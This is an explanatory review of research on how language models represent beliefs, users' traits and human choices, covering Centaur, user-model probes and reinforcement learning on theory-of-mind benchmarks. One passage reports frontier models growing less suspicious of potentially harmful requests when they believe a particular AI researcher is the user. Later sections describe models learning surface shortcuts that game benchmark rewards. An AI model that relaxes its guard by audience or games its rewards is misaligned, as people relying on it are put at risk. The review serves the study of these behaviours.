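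The mechanism that Sahin and colleagues found for both false beliefs and outdated photographs also works on short Python programs. In some of the programs, one variable keeps a copy of a list's old contents after the list changes, much as Sally keeps her old belief. In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads, mainly in layers 29–35, responded to the mismatch in all three cases, and a mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. The researchers then took the difference between the model's internal activity for outdated and current photographs and added it to the model's activity for stories about beliefs. This shifted the answers slightly more than the equivalent difference from belief stories did. The difference from Python programs had about 75% of the effect.

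In people, the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though some studies question how specific this response is. Sahin and colleagues found no equivalent in the models they examined.

The three accounts may describe parts of one process. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch signal determines whether the model fetches the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. Steele and colleagues think their selecting part may be close to the label that starts a lookback, but say that this needs a more direct test.

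Such machinery can form in pretraining. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying the mechanisms of other models, traced "belief heads" in the small model Pythia-1B as they formed, at about the same time as the abilities they support. Disabling the heads confirmed their role. Despite their name, they may not be specific to beliefs. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found would also have looked like belief heads if the researchers had tested only stories about people.

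### The picture a chatbot forms of its user

Language models respond to users as well as describing characters in stories, and a model's estimate of a user can change its response. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such estimates in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. Using thousands of conversations in which language models played the user, they trained probes to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The best probes were 94–98% accurate on conversations held back from training.

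Chen and colleagues then changed the chatbot's estimates of the user. In one example, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. For each attribute, they generated answers to 30 questions for two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its user. GPT-4 matched 93–100% of the pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The probes that read the attributes most accurately were less effective for changing them, so even an accurate probe may not find the part of the model that most affects its behaviour.

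The researchers built these tools into a dashboard that showed the chatbot's current estimates and let users change them. The 19 people who tried it generally appreciated seeing the estimates, and said the dashboard helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. Most were young students or researchers with experience of chatbots, so their reactions may not be typical.

Later work gives reason to doubt how well such probes work on real users. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Chen's probes were trained on whole conversations instead, but those conversations were also artificial.

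Holmov and colleagues instead started from the model's own estimates. They showed a model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. They then learned to compress its internal state into 128 numbers that would make a copy of the model give the same answers without seeing the conversation. Editing these numbers changed 78% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the targeted attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering. But it also changed 37% of the answers about other attributes, so editing a user's apparent income, for example, could change many of the model's other estimates about that user. Changing the user's apparent intentions also affected how often the model refused the same request.

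When the researchers averaged the estimates for all users, the resulting default user was a well-meaning, apolitical European man with a middle income. Only the estimate of good intentions had high confidence, and the others probably reflect the conversations in the sample.

A model's estimate of the user's expertise has a similar effect. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise in three small models and found that strengthening it raised the reading level of their answers. A tutor that misjudged a student's expertise could therefore give explanations that are too hard or too basic.

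Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to extract what a model has inferred about its user from the model's internal activity (*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*). The decoder did better than direct questioning, which suggests that asking a model is not enough to find out what it has inferred. This is a potential weakness of Holmov's method, which relies on the model's answers to define what it has inferred.

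Some of the evidence comes from much stronger models. A method in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses one copy of a model to turn internal activity into text and another to turn the text back into activity. Applied to Claude models up to Opus 4.6, it produced descriptions that included users' traits, such as their gender. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activity and does not directly reward true descriptions. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied behaviour instead. When frontier models including Claude Sonnet 5 inferred that they were talking to a particular well-known AI researcher, they could report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests.

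A clear pattern in a model's internal activity can also have little to do with the user. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined this activity as a model processed written profiles of people's tastes. The profiles formed clearly separate groups, but the groups reflected how the profiles were worded. A probe for the tastes themselves was right 44.9% of the time, whereas always choosing the most common answer would have been right 53.0% of the time.

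### Claims of consciousness and theory of mind

Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so this training might also make a model worse at reasoning about others' minds. Kim, Street and colleagues tested this on three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B) in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness* (July 2026).

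The first intervention removed the direction that leads a model to refuse harmful requests, to imitate a model without safety training. The second added a direction associated with claims of consciousness. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 with the first intervention and to 7.04 with the second. The table shows how their test scores changed, in percentage points.

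| Test | Unmodified models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA (mental states in social stories) | 78.6% | −1.4 | −4.3 |
| HI-ToM (nested beliefs) | 40.5% | +0.2 | −6.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning) | 64.1% | 0.0 | −2.1 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that theory of mind remained intact. The results of the first intervention fit that conclusion, since none of the changes was statistically significant. An earlier paper by the same team, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), reached the same conclusion with a similar intervention and also included questions from *SimpleToM*. But removing the refusal direction changes much more than claims about consciousness, so adding the consciousness direction is the more direct test. Adding it significantly lowered the score on nested beliefs.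 That drop could be due to a general impairment of the models, since their MMLU score also fell slightly, though not significantly.

So a small model can describe itself as having much more of a mind and still answer most questions about other people's minds as well as before. This does not show that self-description and theory of mind are completely separate. Kim and colleagues mention that suppressing claims of consciousness harmed theory of mind in every model they examined when they began the study, but that this changed with newer releases. The result may therefore depend on how developers train a particular model. It has no bearing on whether any of these models is conscious.

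### What internal evidence adds to test scores

Knowing a model's mechanism helps to predict where the model will fail. A model that uses lookbacks, for example, should not depend on the word "thinks". The mechanism also limits what we can infer from a good score about performance on other tasks. Sahin and colleagues expect the mechanism they describe to help with other tasks only when success depends on tracking a difference between two states of affairs. A good score that relies on this mechanism is therefore no reason to think that the same model will be good at working out what a pupil wants.

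A model may have the right mechanism and still fail on harder stories. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sclar and colleagues, who generated stories in which characters come and go, move objects and talk to each other, and selected ones that were difficult for models. GPT-4o got 9% of them right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. The selection partly explains the low scores, but Llama-3.1-70B probably has the lookbacks too, since it is closely related to the model in which Prakash and colleagues traced them.

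The stories in the internal studies are much simpler than conversations with real users. Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so their results explain how it succeeds but provide little evidence about why it fails. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates in which the world changes once. Real users receive new information, change their minds and sometimes hide what they want, and a tutor or adviser would have to track all of this over a long conversation.

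Most of the models are also small and older, because outside researchers can intervene only on models whose internal numbers they can access. Anthropic can examine Claude, but a description of a user's traits is more like a probe reading than an explanation of how the model works out what someone believes.

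## Does training on human choices produce a model of human thinking?

The studies so far mostly tested models on invented characters, whose beliefs followed from what the researchers wrote. Psychologists also have records of each choice that real people made in experiments. These records rarely include what people were thinking, but a model that learns to predict the choices might also represent some of the thinking behind them. The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

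### How Centaur learned

Binz and colleagues first built Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments in plain text. It contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Many of the experiments test how people learn and make decisions, for example by having them choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payouts they have to discover. Each text is the full record of one person's session, including the instructions, what the person saw, every choice, and any feedback.

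They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on these records. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which added 0.15% to the total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

Ordinary text prediction would also have rewarded the model for predicting the instructions and the feedback. Binz and colleagues counted only the person's choices. The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is:

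loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(choice *i* | all earlier text in the session)

P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, and the formula averages the negative logarithm of P over all N choices.

Suppose a record reads "You press J and get 2 points. You press F and get 9 points. You press", and the person presses J again, although F just gave more points. A model that assigned J a probability of 0.7 has a loss of −ln 0.7 = 0.36 on this choice. A model that assigned J only 0.2, because F looks better, has a loss of 1.61. The loss doesn't depend on whether J was a sensible choice, so a model can lower its loss by predicting people's mistakes, but not by predicting how many points J gives this time.

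The loss also rewards a model for being uncertain when people's choices vary. If 70 out of 100 people in this position press J, and the model cannot tell them apart, its best prediction is a 0.7 probability of J, which gives an average loss of 0.61. If it predicted 0.99 instead, the 30 people who press F would raise the average loss to 1.39.

### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average loss was 0.44, which means it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made. The original Llama had a loss of 0.58 (about 56%), and cognitive models, which psychologists design by hand for one type of task, had a loss of 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The comparison probably favours Centaur somewhat, because each cognitive model used the same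 parameters for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier in the session.

The next tests used experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the loss for three of them, where lower is better.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story around a familiar task (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of slot machines (three) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
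| The subject (logical reasoning questions) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The first two are fairly close to the training data, which included the spaceship version and slot-machine tasks with two options or more than three. Logical reasoning is further away, and its result is harder to interpret. The questions came from the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept that format, giving each answer equal probability would produce a loss of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. In that case, fine-tuning may have mainly made the model less confident, without teaching it which wrong answers people choose.

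Predicting one choice at a time is also easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. When Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own choices back into it on a slot-machine task, it scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. In another task, it reproduced the range of strategies people use, not just the average. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing that task better than Llama's did. For people reading unrelated sentences, the improvement over Llama was very small.

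### Does Centaur just continue a pattern of choices?

If someone has pressed J nine times out of ten, J is a good prediction for their next choice in almost any experiment. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from such patterns. Centaur beat those models even when the text described no task. In other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models once Xie and Zhu removed the past choices. People do repeat themselves, so a good model should use past choices, but Centaur may be using them instead of the information about the task.

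Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the tasks when only the past choices were left. It beat them on all four when only the instructions were deleted, and also when it was given a false instruction to always output J. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

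The false instruction is weak evidence for this. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, and the rest of the record showed a person who was plainly not pressing J every time, so ignoring the instruction was the right way to predict that person. A model can also often work out the task without instructions, for example from a line saying that planting a tree would have earned 50 points. Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using more than the choices.

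In August 2026, Oh and Gobet (2026) published a more thorough test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from the records step by step. In the important new step, they kept every sentence but replaced its content with placeholders, so that a participant saw "a shape" and won "some points". This should do little harm to a model that needs only the past choices and the familiar layout.

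They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survives each step:

information retained = (ln *k* − loss on altered text) / (ln *k* − loss on original text)

Here *k* is the number of possible responses, and ln *k* is the loss from guessing evenly among them. With two responses, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss rises from 0.49 to 0.59 when something is removed, it has kept half of its advantage over guessing. The table gives the averages for eight of the models on 27 experiments.

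| What the model sees | Information retained |
|---|---|
| The full record | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Past choices and layout, with placeholders for what the person saw and was told | −0.12 |
| Past choices only, with a minimal description of the possible responses | −0.26 |

Masking what people saw and the feedback they received accounts for 75.7% of the total loss of information, while masking the instructions accounts for only 12.5%. Liu and Ding's result on missing instructions therefore holds, but it doesn't extend to the rest of the text. Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two of their tasks in this set, but not on average.

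The negative scores mean the models were confidently wrong, since a model that had only lost information could still guess evenly and score zero. The models had never seen records full of placeholders in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar text. The test shows that the models depend heavily on content, but it doesn't measure how much one could predict from past choices alone.

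Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. Shuffling barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, and where order carries no information. It did change their predictions in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. We would want both results from a model that had learned how the tasks work.

These were small models, not Centaur. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about Centaur and covers nine studies of how programmers read code. Centaur matched the programmers' answers more closely than Llama did, depended less on the programmers' earlier responses, and benefited more from information about the task. A shortcut based on past choices can't easily explain this.

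### Small models do as well, until the task is new

Results from the same fourteen models show that little of Centaur's accuracy depends on its size. On new participants in familiar experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur if their adapters were large enough. Fine-tuning reduced the smallest Qwen3 model's loss from 0.73 to 0.53, and using a model 23 times larger reduced it by only another 0.02.

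Model size mattered much more on 18 unfamiliar experiments, where the losses of eight comparable models ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on the familiar experiments. On the familiar experiments, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 that had not been trained on human choices, but only three beat it on the unfamiliar ones. So a small model can learn how people behave in a particular set of experiments, but much of what helps with a new one seems to come from pretraining. The results on unfamiliar experiments are more relevant to a tutor or adviser, which will mostly meet situations that no experiment has covered.

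### Noise ceilings and theories

In the example with 70 people pressing J and 30 pressing F, no model could get its average loss below 0.61 without information that distinguishes the two groups. This limit is called a noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could achieve given that people's behaviour is partly random. Psychologists want to know where it lies so they can tell whether a theory predicts poorly because it is wrong or because the behaviour is unpredictable.

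Oh and Gobet propose using models like theirs to estimate how predictable people's choices can be. On familiar experiments, models of very different sizes end up with almost the same loss, which may mean they have reached the limit. The result shows only that people are at least that predictable, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method may be causing the limit. They consider the estimates trustworthy for the types of experiment in Psych-101 but untested for other types.

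Binz and colleagues give an example of how such an estimate can improve a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. On a measure that penalises both errors and complexity, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had rated it positively. A revised rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7 and, unlike Centaur, gives an explicit account of how people might be deciding.

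*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that develop theories from experiments in which Centaur replaces the human participants. Some of these theories also generalise to people.

Oh and Gobet say their models are not theories of cognition, because the models specify no mechanism and don't explain how a person arrives at a choice. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a behavioural proxy, which reproduces what people do, from an explanatory model. They argue that a close match to human behaviour becomes informative when researchers say in advance which part of the model corresponds to which part of human thinking, and then compare models that differ in that part. Binz and colleagues describe Centaur as a step towards a unified theory and leave the theory to future research, so the two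 sides are closer on this point than the title of their paper suggests.

### Assistants predict people less well

Unlike Centaur, which was trained to imitate people, chatbots are trained to be useful. After pretraining, they go through post-training, in which they learn to follow instructions and reason their way to correct answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that post-training makes models worse at predicting people's choices.

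Psych-201, a dataset assembled for this study as a successor to Psych-101, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. The study compared open models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) before and after post-training, using the same kind of loss. Nearly every model predicted people better before post-training. The average difference was 0.11 SD for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 SD for reasoning models, and 0.07 SD for models that had also learned to process images.

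These effects are small but growing. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference rose from 0.02 SD in the second generation to 0.16 SD in version 3.5. Over the same period, the models before post-training got better at predicting people, so post-training undoes more of what the models learn in pretraining.

Post-trained models tend to give one answer a very high probability, which raises their loss when people's answers vary. That alone would not change which answer a model ranks first, but Binz and colleagues found that accuracy also fell. The differences were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. The researchers suggest that people's answers to reasoning problems depend on rules of thumb and biases, which a model picks up from human text and then loses when training rewards correct answers.

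An assistant often has to anticipate human error. A tutor should expect a pupil to add the denominators of two fractions, and a financial adviser should expect a client to keep a losing investment too long. Training for correctness may lead a model to predict that people will be more rational than they are, much as GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour in *SimpleToM* would fear a snake he couldn't see. However, the study measured which response a model gave the highest probability when continuing the record of an experiment. It didn't ask the models what mistakes people tend to make, and an assistant might describe those mistakes well. The finding applies more directly when a developer has an assistant play a student or a survey respondent, because the model then has to make the mistakes itself.

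Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur's fine-tuning is a form of post-training, and it improved predictions on tasks outside its training set by 0.28 SD. The effect apparently depends on which behaviour the training rewards.

### From people in general to one person

People often get a chatbot to imitate someone by describing that person to it. Where the information was available, Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the records. This made almost no difference to predictions of what each person did, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. It didn't help even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

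Past behaviour seems to be more useful. In Psych-101 nobody appears in more than one experiment, so Centaur could not learn whether a person who takes risks in one task also does so in another. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had about 600 people complete several of twelve tasks and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict each person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. For tasks about risk and delay, the model's loss was 0.79 with the person's own history, 0.86 with someone else's, and 0.89 with none. So the model learned something about the individual, although seeing someone else's history also helped a little.

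Having the right person's history helped less on the other types of task. Compared with a version without this cross-task training, the model did slightly better on nine of the tasks left out of training and slightly worse on three. A record of how someone solves one kind of problem may therefore help a system predict how they will approach another, but so far only a little.

### Training a model to explain the choice

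Centaur predicts a choice without giving a reason. Zhu and Xie, who raised the objection about past choices, tried a different approach with several colleagues in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025). They used about 14,500 choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain against a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, had to write out its reasoning and then predict what share of people would choose the second option.

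The reward was 1 minus the gap between the predicted and actual shares. If 71% of people chose the second option and the model predicted 60%, it received 0.89. For each problem the model wrote twelve answers, and training made the better-than-average ones more likely. The model also received a small bonus for giving its reasoning first and its prediction in the right format, but the reward did not include a score for the quality of the reasoning.

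On new problems, the trained model predicted about as well as versions fine-tuned directly on the human data. To test whether the written reasoning affected the predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final answers and had the original and trained models each continue from the other's reasoning. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Model making the prediction | With its own reasoning | With the other model's reasoning |
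|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| Trained | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

An error of 0.0694 means predictions typically miss by about 26 percentage points, and an error of 0.0148 means they miss by about 12. The original model did almost as well as the trained one when it was given the trained model's reasoning, and the trained model lost its whole advantage when it was given the original model's. Reasoning from the directly fine-tuned models did not help the original model.

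The written reasoning therefore affects the prediction, but it may not describe how people decide. Some of the trained model's reasoning steps already state which option people will prefer, so the other model may partly have copied that conclusion. The reasoning does depend on the data. When the researchers replaced the human choices with those of an imaginary population that always takes the gamble with the higher average payout, the model wrote mostly about average payouts. It still occasionally mentioned people's dislike of risk, which played no part in those choices.

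The method also depends on what the model already knows. It worked poorly on a 2-billion-parameter model, which failed to calculate average payouts, even though fine-tuning the same model directly on the choices worked well. Zhu and colleagues expect this kind of training to bring out theories that a model has already read about. A model trained only on text from before 1979, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published their theory of how people weigh gains, losses and risks, would probably not have discovered that theory this way.

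## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to infer mental states?

Zhu and colleagues' model learned to write useful reasoning about people's choices, although it was rewarded only for accurate predictions. Researchers have tried similar training on mental states, with two kinds of reward. The first rewards correct answers to theory-of-mind questions, so someone has to supply those answers beforehand. The second rewards guesses about what a person wants or believes when those guesses explain what the person did, so it doesn't require a record of what the person thought.

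### Rewarding right answers

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on stories with questions about the characters' minds. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives an answer, and receives:

reward = format + accuracy

The format score is 1 if the reasoning and the answer each appear in the required place, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score is 1 if the answer matches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

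For each question, the model writes eight responses and, as in Zhu and colleagues' study, training favours those that score above average. If all eight have the right format but only two have the right answer, those two score 2 and the others score 1, so training makes those two more likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

The content of the reasoning has no effect on the reward. A response earns 2 points whether it works out what Sally saw or follows a surface rule that happens to produce "basket". This kind of training can therefore teach theory of mind only if the questions are hard to answer in any other way.

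Zhong and colleagues began to doubt that models were learning to infer mental states when they trained one on Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM's computer-generated stories have characters who enter and leave rooms and move things. Its questions nest up to four beliefs. For example, "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are?" nests three. The trained model scored over 95% on the third- and fourth-order questions but only 89.5% on the easier first- and second-order ones. Its reasoning was also odd. In one response, it worked out where Jack thought the beans were and gave that location as the answer, without checking what Nathan or Emma had seen.

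The researchers then looked through the questions by hand and found a rule that answers nearly all of them. The rule is to say where the object was when the outermost character (Nathan, in the example) left the scene, and it scores 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. For a simple question about Sally, this matches sensible reasoning, because Sally does think the marble is where it was when she left. But the rule ignores all but one character in a nested question, and a few lines of code can apply it without representing any beliefs.

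### Auditing the questions

Zhong and colleagues next audited eight popular datasets with two checks. In the first, a language model reads a sample of questions and answers and proposes rules that might find the right answer without the intended reasoning. The researchers turn each rule into a short program and run it on other questions from the dataset. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by a statistically significant margin of at least 20 percentage points. The second check measures how much surface features, such as the length of an answer option or the words it shares with the story, reveal about which option is correct. It flags a dataset that scores at least 0.15 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

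Four of the eight datasets failed. The table shows the main rules for each.

| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the outermost character left | 95% |
| ExploreToM | For questions about rooms, name the only or most prominent room. Otherwise name the last container mentioned | 87% |
| FANToM | Answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the excerpt. Never choose the option that says the text "does not provide" the information | 86% where the rules apply |
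| ToMi | For "really" or "now", name the last container. For "beginning", name the first | 75% |

The ToMi result differs from the others because a question like "Where is the apple really?" is about the apple's location, not anyone's belief, so naming the last container is the right method. The rules for ToMi show that much of the dataset doesn't test theory of mind, which is a good reason not to train on it, but they don't show that its belief questions can be answered with a shortcut.

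The four datasets that passed (OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM) also ask about things like intentions and attitudes, which a reader can't infer just by tracking an object. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets may still contain shortcuts that neither check found.

### Higher scores on one test, lower on another

To see how flawed questions affect a model, Zhong and colleagues trained models on ExploreToM and tested them on both ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

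| Training on ExploreToM | Score on ExploreToM | Score on Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised, on answers only | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every method raised the ExploreToM score by more than 30 points and lowered the Hi-ToM score by more than 8. A model with 3 billion parameters did about as well on ExploreToM as the larger one, presumably because simple rules don't take much capacity to learn. Hi-ToM is a strange choice for the second test, since it also failed the audit. Its scores show that what the model learned from ExploreToM doesn't carry over, but they are a poor measure of how well it reasons about beliefs. The reasoning itself is better evidence. Other language models rated its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before the reinforcement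 learning and 1.0 afterwards.

These findings help explain two earlier studies. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. After training on first- to third-order questions from Hi-ToM, the model scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. We would expect this result from a model that had found the rule about the outermost character, but it would be very surprising from one that was reasoning through four nested beliefs. Training only on fourth-order questions lowered the first-order score from 65.8% to 35.0%.

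The skills also depended on the form of the question. After training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, the model's score on them rose from 27.0% to 91.5%, but it got no better at listing which characters in the same conversations knew a particular fact. On OpenToM, which Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%.

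The other study, *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on answers alone. The supervised models often did as well or better. The standard 7-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 87.3% on Hi-ToM after supervised fine-tuning and 83.3% after reinforcement learning. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning also made the written reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues concluded that the tests may not require explicit reasoning about mental states. That seems right for these tests, since all the datasets in the study later failed the audit.

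### Training on cleaner questions

On datasets that passed, reinforcement learning with written reasoning came out ahead. OpenToM consists of stories and ToMATO of conversations.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | OpenToM | ToMATO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 67.5% |
| Supervised, on answers only | 83.1% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% | 87.1% |
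| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from practising the questions, which supervised training also provides. Reinforcement learning's extra six points on OpenToM come from the harder questions. Both methods reached 95.0% on first-order questions about objects, but on second-order ones reinforcement learning reached 87.7% and supervised training 77.3%. On questions about a character's attitude, reinforcement learning scored 76% and supervised training 65%. In tests that combine text with video, reinforcement learning's average advantage was 7.5 points.

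Zhong and colleagues also made small changes to test items that reversed the right answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The supervised model's score on OpenToM fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, while the reinforcement-learning model's fell only from 89.1% to 81.2%, so it depended less on familiar wording. Its written reasoning also helped the untrained model, whose score rose from 46.4% to 74.7% when it was given that reasoning with the final answers removed.

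The skill transferred only weakly to other questions. The model trained on OpenToM with reinforcement learning scored 70.4% on ToMATO, up from 67.5% before any training, while the supervised model dropped to 56.8%. The reinforcement learning model gained only 2.9 points on ToMATO, compared with 42.7 on OpenToM, so most of what it learned seems to be specific to OpenToM. Still, Sarangi and Salam's title is probably too broad, because the same small model did learn something transferable from better questions.

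The comparison also favours reinforcement learning because the supervised model was trained only to give answers, while the other model was trained to reason before answering. Supervised training on well-written reasoning might close the gap, but Zhong and colleagues left it out because such reasoning is expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning did worse than supervised training on both datasets, so the reward alone can't explain the advantage.

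### Rewarding more than the answer

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so some researchers also reward parts of the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues found that about half of the genuine mistakes came from losing track of whose mind or which object the question was about. They gave an extra point for correctly naming who is thinking about whom at every level of a nested question, which raised the OpenToM score from 89.1% to 90.6%. *ZenGen* (2026) goes further and scores the reasoning against written criteria for what a socially valid explanation has to take into account. Such criteria give the model more to learn from, but someone has to write them, and a model can learn to satisfy them without reasoning better.

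A different extension addresses a gap reported in *SimpleToM*, where models correctly identified that Mary was unaware of the mould but predicted that she would act as if she knew. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives to what they believe and do. A rule for Mary's case might be that if someone can't see a problem, they don't know about it and carry on as normal. Across four benchmarks, this worked better than prompting, supervised fine-tuning or ordinary written reasoning. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters also helped GPT-4o-mini, which was not trained this way.

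Even these rewards depend on questions about characters who never respond. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish predicting what a partner will do from adapting to that partner during an interaction. They found that many open models predicted well but adapted badly, even to partners whose behavior was very simple. Zhong and colleagues tested only question answering, and they list this as a limitation of their work.

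### Rewarding an explanation of behaviour

MindZero, which Zhang and colleagues built, learns from behaviour and has to help someone while they act. At each step, the model sees what a person has done so far and writes a list of hypotheses about the person's mental state, with a probability for each. The reward then applies Bayesian inverse planning to that list:

reward = Σ *qᵢ* ln(*Lᵢ* × *Pᵢ*) − Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*

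Both sums run over the hypotheses. For hypothesis *i*, *qᵢ* is the probability the model outputs, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Lᵢ* is the action likelihood and *Pᵢ* is the prior, the two quantities that inverse planning multiplies. The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to hypotheses that were plausible to begin with and that make the actions likely. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one hypothesis and grows as the model spreads its probability more evenly.

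In the kitchen example from the first section, tea and juice start out equally likely. After one step to the left, the product *L* × *P* is 0.45 for tea and 0.15 for juice. If the model's answer is 75% tea and 25% juice, the first sum is 0.75 × ln 0.45 + 0.25 × ln 0.15 = −1.07. Adding the entropy, 0.56, gives a reward of −0.51. The table compares this with two other answers. Figures are rounded after the calculation.

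| Stated probabilities (tea/juice) | First sum | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | −0.80 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| 75/25 | −1.07 | 0.56 | −0.51 |
| 50/50 | −1.35 | 0.69 | −0.65 |

The model gets the highest reward by answering 75/25, the correct split by Bayes' rule. That reward is the logarithm of the sum of the two products, ln 0.60 = −0.51, and any other split earns less. The model therefore learns from the reward how uncertain to be, even though nobody tells it which drink the person wanted.

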